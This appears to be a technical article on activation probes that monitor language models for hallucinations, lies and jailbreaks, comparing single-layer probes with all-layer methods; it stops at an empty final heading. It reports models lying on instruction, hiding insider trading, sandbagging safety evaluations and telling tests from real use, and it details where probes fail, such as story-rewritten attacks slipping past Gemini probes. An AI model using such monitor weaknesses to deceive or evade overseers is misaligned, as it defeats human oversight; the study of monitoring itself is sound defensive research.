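# Monitoring language models through all their layers instead of one

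## What a monitor can read inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96) and predict the next token only after the last layer. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, usually several thousand numbers long. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states, and whoever runs the model can record them. An activation monitor is a program that checks the activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble those from known bad cases, such as an invented fact, a lie, or a harmless-looking request for help with a crime.

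Most activation monitors look at a single layer. Newer work, much of it from 2025 and 2026, tracks activations through all the layers, because the way they change from the first layer to the last may carry information that no single layer has. Whether it does depends a good deal on how a transformer stores what it has already computed.

### How a token moves through the layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that interpretability researchers now commonly use. A lookup step, the embedding, gives the token a starting vector. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the output back in. No layer replaces the vector, so at any height it equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers below have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual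 stream. In symbols, with h(l) for a token's stream after layer l,

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where f stands for whatever the next layer computes (each layer has its own f). At the top a last step, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

The formula leaves out that f also depends on other tokens. In each layer, attention adds one vector to the token's stream, then a feed-forward network adds another (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, 2023). The feed-forward network uses only the token's own stream, but attention copies in information from the streams of earlier tokens, which is why a monitor can often judge a whole prompt from the activations of its last token. The formula also omits layer normalization, a rescaling step in real models, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)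 treats the additive form as schematic.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever an early layer adds is still there many layers later unless a layer in between subtracts it, so one late layer might be enough for a monitor. But Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components clear out what earlier layers wrote, perhaps because the stream has limited room. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. The architecture allows for either a little or a lot of useful evidence to disappear this way, so experiments have to measure how much does.

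### The grid of layers and tokens

Suppose a toy model with three layers answers a question about Australia's capital with "The capital is Sydney", and suppose each word is one token. Its activations form a grid:

| | The | capital | is | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) | h(3,4) |
| Layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) |
| Layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) |

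Each cell h(l,t) is a whole vector, the residual stream of token t after layer l. A snapshot is one row, the activations of a single layer read separately from the others. A depth trajectory is one column read upwards, the series of vectors for one token from the first layer to the last. A token trajectory follows one row from "The" to "Sydney", with the layer fixed.

Real grids are large. The detector ACT-ViT reads the grid of a whole answer. It merges the layers into eight groups and cuts the answer off at 100 tokens, but the input for one answer is still 6.25 MiB, according to *ActMap* (2026).

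Papers use the word "trajectory" for movement in either direction, across layers or across tokens, which causes confusion. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), it means movement up through the layers. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), it means movement from token to token at the final layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) combines the two into one path that goes up through the layers for the first token, then up again for the second, and so on. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows a model from one reasoning step to the next and predicts from the late steps whether a maths answer will be correct. Each of its classifiers uses a single layer, so despite its title, it isn't evidence for reading many layers.

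Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, keep the two directions apart with a formula for each:

change from token to token = ‖h(l,t) − h(l,t−1)‖

change from layer to layer = ‖h(l,t) − h(l−1,t)‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, and the difference inside the second pair is the token's displacement. When Furuya and Tanimura compared correct and incorrect solutions by Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, the change from token to token differed across a broad range of upper layers, while the change from layer to layer differed at only a few depths.

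### Linear probes

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each number in the activation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe has 4,097 numbers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula at a layer 95% of the way up the model to give each token of an answer a probability that it belongs to an invented name, date or citation.

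To train a probe, researchers run labeled texts through the model and save the activations at the chosen layer. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for the bad texts and low for the good ones.

A text has many tokens, so a monitor needs a rule for turning their activations into one score. Common choices are to average over all tokens or to use only the last. EleutherAI, an open research group, found that averaging did better on one collection of datasets and the last token on another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these requests in very long prompts. Taking the peak of a running average instead cut the misses to below 2% but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to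 13.6%. Both probes used the same layer. A comparison between a single-layer monitor and an all-layer one therefore means little if they also combine tokens differently.

An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, and the system can then block the request, stop the answer or call for a closer look. "Runtime" monitoring computes the score while the model reads or writes. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only a small multiplication. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model check every conversation can double the computation if that model is about as capable as the first. Their probes score the prompt as the model reads it. The probes Obeso and colleagues built score each token as it appears, so a system could stop an answer halfway through.

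### Hallucinations, lies and jailbreaks

A probe is only as good as its labels, and the labels for all three usual targets are less reliable than one might expect.

A hallucination is a plausible-sounding statement that is factually wrong. To label one, researchers usually ask the model a question with a known answer and compare its reply with that reference answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a rule for short factual questions in which a reply is correct if it contains the text of the reference answer. In a hand-checked sample, the rule was right in more than 95% of English cases. "I don't know" counts as a hallucination under this rule, but never under the instructions that *CrossHallu* (2026) gives to a language model acting as judge.

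*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more systematic fault. Many automatic labelling methods check whether the reference supports everything in the reply, so they label a correct reply as a hallucination if it adds a true detail missing from the reference. On the paper's 900 hand-labelled answers, the automatic methods agreed with the human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. For longer texts, which take more work to label, Obeso and colleagues had a language model look up each name, date and citation on the web. When they planted 904 errors to test this procedure, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the untouched items.

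Deception is harder to label, because the label depends on what the model believes to be true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses the common working definition, a false statement that the model believes to be false. Its main test set starts with trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and the researchers then instruct the model to lie. This method can still mislabel answers, because an instruction to play a role might temporarily change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is not a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus more narrowly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to plant a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples of it that anyone could label with confidence.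 Some labels in existing datasets are also in doubt. Cooney and colleagues ran an automatic check, itself fallible, on one published collection of lies, and it disagreed with the label on 34% of the samples marked as lying.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it would otherwise refuse. Kramár and colleagues took attack requests vetted by security experts and applied known jailbreaking tricks to them, such as appending a suffix that throws the model off. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, rewrite attacks as stories, and checked that the replies were harmful, since a rewrite can accidentally turn an attack into an innocent question. The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks, because a test set without harmless security questions would make their averaging linear probe look far better. The probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts but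 11% of those questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

### Two ways to score a detector

The usual metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gao (2026) stresses in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that this definition includes no threshold, whereas a working monitor must have one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does use a threshold, set so that the monitor flags no more than a chosen share of good cases, say 5%. Recall is then the share of bad cases it catches.

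Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different numbers of bad texts at the same false-positive limit. Suppose each detector ranks 100 good texts and 10 bad ones. Detector A ranks six good texts highest, then all ten bad texts, then the other 94 good ones. Each bad text ranks above 94 of the 100 good texts, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the monitor may flag at most 5% of the good texts, its threshold must be above every bad text, and recall is zero. Detector B ranks nine bad texts highest, and the tenth ranks above only 40 good texts. It orders 940 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.94, but it catches nine of the ten bad texts at the same 5% limit.

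Gao tested a monitor that resembles detector A. It averages activations to predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 bad cases. The gap is partly due to counting, because the AUROC treats each attempt at a task separately, while a false alarm on any of ten attempts counts as a false alarm for the whole task. On another benchmark, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of bad cases at the 5% setting.

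Monitors need a low false-positive rate because harmless traffic is so plentiful. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. For costly, high-stakes monitoring, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that recall at around that rate can matter more than AUROC. But recall is more sensitive to how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a well-known deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, with a reported recall of 96% at 1% false positives. They found that the released code set its threshold from individual token scores, although the monitor judged whole replies by their average score. Correcting the threshold reduced recall to 73.2%.

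### One layer or all of them

A monitor that follows activations through every layer might catch hallucinations, lies and jailbreaks better than one that reads a single layer, but it also takes more computation. Some researchers think a well-chosen layer already contains what a monitor needs, and that a simple probe there is hard to beat. Others want to combine all the layers. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), for instance, looks for a signature of hallucination across the entire residual stream. Damirchi and colleagues instead measure how activations change from layer to layer. They argue that raw activations largely reflect which words are present, while the changes isolate what each layer does with those words. A fourth approach uses a technique called the logit lens to get a next-token prediction at every layer, and treats the depth at which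 that prediction stops changing as the warning sign.

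## The case for probing one well-chosen layer

Suppose that layer m of a model marks false statements by shifting the residual stream along a fixed direction w. A linear probe with weights w measures that shift. Since later layers only add to the stream, the probe's score at a higher layer l is

w · h(l) = w · h(m) + w · (the sum of what layers m+1 to l add)

If those later layers mostly compute other things, their outputs have almost no component along w, so the last term is close to zero and the score barely changes from m to l. A monitor that reads both layers then computes nearly the same score twice. Averaging the two scores wouldn't cancel much noise, because the residual stream carries the noise at layer m forward along with the signal. The monitor therefore needs only one layer, chosen after the shift appears and before anything overwrites it.

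A probe on one layer also has far fewer parameters to fit. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. A linear probe on one layer has 8,193 parameters, while a linear probe on all 80 layers joined together has 655,361. With a few hundred labelled examples, the bigger probe has many more ways to fit chance patterns in the training set. Penalizing large weights reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The small probe is also easier to inspect because it gives every token a score, so a researcher can see which words set off an alarm.

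### A deception probe trained on simple facts

The deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, discussed earlier for its threshold, performed well with one layer and very simple training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The method presents a simple factual statement to the model twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The method drops the last five tokens of each statement, so the activations stop at something like "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. That leaves the effect of the instruction, which the method treats as an intention to deceive.

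The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried linear probes on Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developers train them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. Probes trained on unrelated truthfulness data detected false answers about as accurately as the model did when asked to classify its own replies, and used less compute.

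The deception probe has known faults. It sometimes fires on completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that it often flags fiction and role-play. One might hope that more layers would fix this, but Natarajan and colleagues found a much bigger lever elsewhere. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among these four choices, and they repeated it on Llama-3.3-70B:

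| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair (system prompt) | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The layer's 2.7% share depends on how widely the researchers varied the layer, and they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, compared with dozens of instruction pairs. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so all three sit between the middle and about three quarters of the way up. The layer's share would surely have been larger if they had also tested layer 2. The table does support the narrower conclusion that, within a sensible range of depths, the wording of two short instructions matters far more than the exact layer.

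Another result from the same paper is arguably better evidence for probing a single layer. With the original instruction pair, a layer-20 probe on Gemma averaged an AUROC of only 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues then trained fresh probes at the same layer on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Nine of the ten reached at least 0.993. Some of that may come from quirks of each dataset, such as wording that only its deceptive answers share. Still, layer 20 held enough information to separate the answers almost perfectly, and the original probe used the wrong direction. For the lies told under pressure, instructions about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers picked that pair after seeing the results,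 so 0.697 is closer to an upper limit than to the score a monitor would get in practice.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and ran eight published linear probes on the answers. Many failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same character description, so the description could not be used to tell them apart. To find out why, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer "(13)" breaks the format while the wrong answer "[11]" obeys it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth gets these backwards.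 Every published probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then kept the probe linear but changed the training data to elementary facts plus answers that conflict with an instruction, and the new probe passed all three. One of the tests looks quite similar to that training data, which makes the pass less impressive, but the new probe was also the best at separating true from false answers in role-play.

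### Why the middle often beats the top

The last layer is often a worse place to probe than an earlier one, even if the stream carries everything upward. Boxo and Yoo (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments by Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle and dipped slightly towards the end.

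Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the same hump outside monitoring. They used the activations of every layer as text embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and scored them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

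Their explanation is compression. For one prompt, they measure how widely the token vectors spread at each layer with an entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total spread that falls along the i-th main direction. Vectors that all lie along one direction give S = 0, and vectors spread evenly over ten directions give log 10. In Pythia, a family of small open models, S drops sharply in the middle layers, and more so in the larger models. Skean and colleagues read the drop as the model throwing away local detail while keeping what the text is about. Towards the top, the activations become specialized for predicting the next token, and a probe looking for something else has to work around that.

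Image models give this explanation some support. In four image transformers that don't predict their input piece by piece, performance improves steadily up to the last layer. A fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, has the mid-depth dip, and its best layers are there. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The direct evidence linking the spread of the vectors to task scores comes from a single model with 410 million parameters.

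Boxo and Yoo also checked how often one layer repeats the same information. They trained a probe, removed the direction it had found from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. This complicates the picture of a single direction w, but it gives little reason to think that one layer lacks evidence.

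### Choosing the layer by intrinsic dimension

Choosing a layer "somewhere in the middle" still leaves a dozen or more candidates. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for picking one without using any labels. The rule uses intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without losing much information. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any spot on the sheet. Similarly, the activations of several thousand answers at one layer may have 4,096 coordinates each but lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

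To estimate that number, Wang and colleagues take each point's distance to its nearest neighbour and to its second nearest, and divide the second distance by the first. For points in d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds x is

P(ratio > x) = x^(−d)

In one dimension, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does, because there are so many directions in which another neighbour can be almost as close. The ratios of these two distances at a layer therefore give an estimate of the dimension d.

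Intrinsic dimension usually peaks in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the middle peak reflects meaning and the late one reflects surface wording, which returns as the model prepares to output a token. Their rule, the "first effective peak" (FEPoID), checks the peaks in order from the first layer up. It skips a peak if the curve drops at the next layer but then climbs steadily and is above the peak a few layers later. Say the estimates for a 12-layer model are 5, 9, 12, 11, 13, 15, 18, 17, 14, 13, 16 and 21, and the rule looks three layers ahead. Layer 3 is a peak at 12, but the next three values are 11, 13 and 15, so the rule skips it. After layer 7 the curve falls from 18 to 13, so the rule picks layer 7 and the search stops before the 21 at layer 12.

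Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect hallucinations from the last token of each answer, and compared ways to choose the layer. "Lowest validation loss" in the table means training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out answers. The figures are average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets:

| How the layer is chosen | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Mistral-7B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Mistral-7B, summaries |
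|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

A bad rule for choosing the layer clearly hurts performance. The two best rules perform about equally well on questions, but the peak rule does somewhat better on summaries. It also picks layers that perform close to the best available. When Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression on the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the three layers on either side, the chosen layer was the best of the seven or within 0.003 of the best on all five question datasets. Neighbouring layers were sometimes much worse. On one dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.792 one layer up, then recovered to 0.856 at the next. This looks more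 like an unstable probe than a real property of the model.

The biggest gain in the paper came from reading the activation at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token. This raised the peak rule's average from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to ramble after it has answered and sometimes contradicts itself. For Mistral-7B, which usually stops after one sentence, the average rose from 0.853 to 0.869.

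### Halfway up Gemini

Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini read a single layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues focused on how to combine tokens, because existing probes failed on long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. When they computed the weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and used the highest result, the probe missed 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

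Reading one layer made an automated search over probe designs practical, because the team could save the activations to disk once and reuse them for each of the roughly 2,500 designs the search tried. Storage for a multi-layer probe grows with the number of layers, and Kramár and colleagues note that a team at Anthropic training such probes recommends regenerating the activations during training instead of saving them. Labeling was not a great burden either, since the final training set had 3,175 examples.

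The chosen probe had a weighted test error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and the probe still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash did. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on these findings. The results are good evidence that probing one middle layer is enough to be useful, but they don't show whether probing more layers would catch the rewritten attacks, because Kramár and colleagues didn't test any all-layer probe, which they list as a limitation.

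### When the best layer moves

The main objection to probing one layer is that nobody can say in advance which layer is best. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied substantially between datasets and models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a more alarming case, in which a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset of lies at layer 40 and 0.109 at layer 20. At layer 20 the probe ranked honest answers above lies 89% of the time, so the direction it had learned from other data was reversed there. The low score therefore doesn't mean that layer 20 lacks the information.

 

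An operator who learns of the reversal only after deployment gets no use from the buried information. But the dataset is unusual. The paper's random baseline scores as high as 0.926 on it, and even the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The usual way to choose a layer is to try every one on held-out data and keep the best. In Wang and colleagues' timings, training a probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and comparing validation losses took about 30 seconds, while using intrinsic dimension took 10. They call evaluating each layer in full impractical, but the search takes little extra time for anyone who already has labels and saved activations.

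Choosing a single layer using held-out data only works if those data resemble the text the monitor will be used on. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares probes at layers 20 to 40 on lies that a model tells under instruction and lies that it tells unprompted. Probes trained and tested on replies with unprompted lies had almost the same accuracy at every layer, between 0.914 and 0.929, so held-out data of that kind gave no reason to prefer one layer to another. On instructed lies, the same type of probe scored 0.82 at layer 25 and 0.98 at layer 30. A probe trained on prompts that ask for deception and tested on replies with unprompted lies scored 0.50 at layer 20, no better than chance, and 0.87 at layer 35. These figures come from a single random seed, and failures of transfer have other causes besides depth. But they imply that choosing the layer requires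 some labelled examples of the kind of lie the probe wasn't trained on. Such examples are fairly easy to collect for invented facts in trivia answers, but much harder for strategic deception.

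## The case for combining all layers

If a monitor reads every layer, its operator doesn't have to choose one, and that benefit alone might justify the extra layers. Many researchers also think that different layers hold different parts of the evidence, so a monitor that combines them could outperform even the best single layer. Experiments often fail to separate these two benefits because they compare the combination with a weaker single layer than a careful search would have found.

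### How far the best layer moves

Some of the largest movements on record concern evaluation awareness, which here means information inside a model that distinguishes a test from real use. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for it in 11 open models. At each layer, Manek took 203 pairs of prompts, one labelled as a test and the other as real use, and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. The resulting direction then scored 400 prompts from a public benchmark, half of them tests. The layer that separated the two halves best was in very different places:

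| Model | Depth of best layer | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 97% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 56% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 2% | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 3% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 89% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 30% | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 43% | 0.694 |

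Manek interprets the Qwen and Gemma rows as showing that the best layer to monitor shifts from late to early as models grow. An operator who tuned a monitor on the 3B Qwen model and kept the same relative depth for the 14B model would be monitoring late layers when early ones work better.

The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit it, and Gemma 27B's peak AUROC of 0.586 is so close to chance that its depth means little. The 14B Qwen model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, where the residual stream is still at or next to the embedding. A probe that averages over all the tokens there may mostly detect which words the prompt contains. Manek cautiously suggests instead that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier.

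Other work on the same benchmark finds less dramatic results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 35 models from seven families. The median depth of the best layer was 46%, and very few models peaked beyond the midpoint. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the best probes for Llama-3.3-70B were at layers 23 and 24 of 80, with AUROCs up to 0.829, while a probe at layer 71 reached 0.642. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also finds the best layers in the early-to-middle part of models from four families. The late-to-early shift was found in two families on one benchmark and may not hold for others. It is much safer to say that the best depth differs between models.

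The best layer for detecting hallucinations also varies between models. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate logistic regression for every combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last three tokens of each answer. On one dataset of questions about films, the most informative layers were around the middle of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but at the end of Qwen2.5-7B. The best combination for Mistral was layer 14 at the first token. On each of the other two models, this combination gave an AUROC about 0.07 lower than that model's own best combination, though part of the difference comes from the token rather than the layer.

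### Averaging probes and joining activations

The simplest way to use several layers is a per-layer ensemble, which trains a separate probe on each and averages their scores:

s = (1/K) · Σ (w(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The sum runs over the K layers in the ensemble, and each layer l has its own weights w(l) and constant b(l). *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, fits six linear probes independently at depths from 30% to 90%.

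How much averaging helps depends on whether the probes make different mistakes. Suppose each score contains noise with variance v, and the noise in any two scores has correlation r. The noise in the average then has variance

v · (r + (1 − r)/K)

Averaging ten layers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts the variance to 28% of a single layer's. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance only falls to 91%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 90%. The correlation between neighbouring layers is probably closer to 0.9, because the residual stream carries noise forward. An ensemble therefore gains more from layers that are far apart.

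An all-layer probe instead joins the activations into one long vector and trains a single set of weights on it:

s = w(1) · h(1) + w(2) · h(2) + … + w(L) · h(L) + b

This looks almost identical, and any average of linear probes is indeed a joined probe with particular weights. But training all the weights together lets the probe use one layer to correct another. Imagine that some reading in the activations depends on the topic of an answer, and that lying raises it by 2 between layers 10 and 20:

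| Answer | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Average | Layer 20 minus layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, topic A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest, topic B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lie, topic A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lie, topic B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

No threshold on layer 10, on layer 20 or on their average separates the lies from the honest answers. A probe on the joined activations can separate them perfectly by giving layer 10 a weight of −1 and layer 20 a weight of +1. So a plain linear probe on joined activations can detect a change between layers, if the change lies along a fixed direction and the training data are good enough to reveal it.

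### Attention across layers

The weights of a joined probe are the same for every input. If the useful layer differs from one answer to the next, a monitor might do better by deciding each time where to look. This is the idea behind CLAP, the probe introduced in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. It takes the activations of the last token of an answer at every layer and shrinks each to 128 numbers. It then treats the layers as if they were the words of a sentence and feeds them to a small transformer of its own, together with an extra summary vector. In simplified form, attention gives layer l the weight

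a(l) = exp(q · k(l)) / Σ exp(q · k(j))

where q comes from the summary vector, k(l) comes from the activation at layer l, and the sum runs over all layers j. The summary vector collects information from the layers in proportion to these weights, and a linear classifier turns the result into a probability of hallucination.

On test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, CLAP's gains were small. Its AUROC, averaged over up to three tasks for each of five language models, was 0.001 to 0.016 higher than that of the better of two last-layer probes. The last layer is also a weak baseline, since probes on middle layers often do better.

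A harder comparison used 20 pairs of datasets, training on one and testing on the other. One baseline was a linear probe at the layer that did best on held-out data from the training domain, which is how a sensible operator would choose. CLAP's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher than this probe's on four of the language models and 1.6% lower on the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B. CLAP also beat a majority vote among the probes at all layers, by 1.3% to 5.9% on every model. These gains suggest that the vote did about as well as the best validated layer on three models and clearly worse on the other two. Reading all layers evidently doesn't help if the monitor combines them badly, as a vote does by counting a useless layer as much as a good one and ignoring how confident each probe is.

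It is less clear that attention is what makes CLAP work. The paper compares it with simpler ways of combining all the layers of Llama-7B, a model with 32 of them:

| How the layers are combined | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each coordinate across layers | 4,000 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Shrunk to 128 numbers each, then joined | 528,000 | 0.827 | 0.870 |
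| Attention across layers (CLAP) | 1.1 million | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Plain joining did slightly better than attention with half the parameters. Taking the largest value did much worse, presumably because it discards the information about which layer each value came from. The paper argues that attention helps on unfamiliar data, but in the test it cites, on questions about which country a city is in, every method had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58. CLAP's lead over a joined probe of similar size was smaller than the spread between random seeds.

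### The activation grid as an image

CLAP reads one token, while ACT-ViT, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues built, treats the whole grid of layers and tokens as an image. Each cell in this grid holds several thousand activation values, whereas a pixel in a colour photograph holds only three numbers, for red, green and blue.

To make the grid manageable, ACT-ViT keeps only the largest value of each coordinate within each group of layers. A linear map called the adapter then compresses each cell to a shorter vector. The detector cuts the result into rectangular patches and passes them to a vision transformer, a network designed to relate the patches of an image to one another.

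ACT-ViT gives each language model its own adapter, which it applies to all of that model's layers. The reasoning is that the residual stream keeps the meaning of each direction roughly constant with depth. The adapters feed into a shared vision transformer, so ACT-ViT can learn from hallucinations by several models at once. To monitor a new model, researchers can train only a new adapter and leave the vision transformer unchanged.

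Across 15 combinations of language models and datasets, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that ACT-ViT consistently outperformed traditional probes, even when it was trained on a single language model. When it was adapted to a new dataset from a language model already in its training data, about 5% of the usual training data was often enough to beat a probe trained on all of it. These results are useful when labels are scarce, but they are weaker evidence for combining layers, because a traditional probe reads one layer at one token and ACT-ViT reads many of both. The location of the signal in the heatmaps varied across tokens as well as layers, so using the entire answer could account for much of the gain.

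Some researchers who favour several layers stop well short of all of them. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, use only layers 15 to 23 of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each layer they summarize the answer's tokens by their peak values, by their high and low percentiles, and by the percentiles of the change to the next layer. Each summary is a table X with a row for each layer and a column for each feature, which they compress from both sides:

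G = Aᵀ X B

A replaces the nine layers with five mixtures of layers, and B replaces thousands of features with 64 mixtures of features. For the changes between layers, A produces four mixtures. The method chooses A and B to preserve as much of the variation in X as possible. Three such tables give 896 numbers per answer, and only the final classifier, a random forest, needs hallucination labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, compressing layers and features separately takes 1.31 million coefficients, while an ordinary compression of the whole table at once would take 52.2 million. The approach assumes that much of what the nine layers contain is redundant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every layer adds something of its own.

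### Anthropic's all-layer probe

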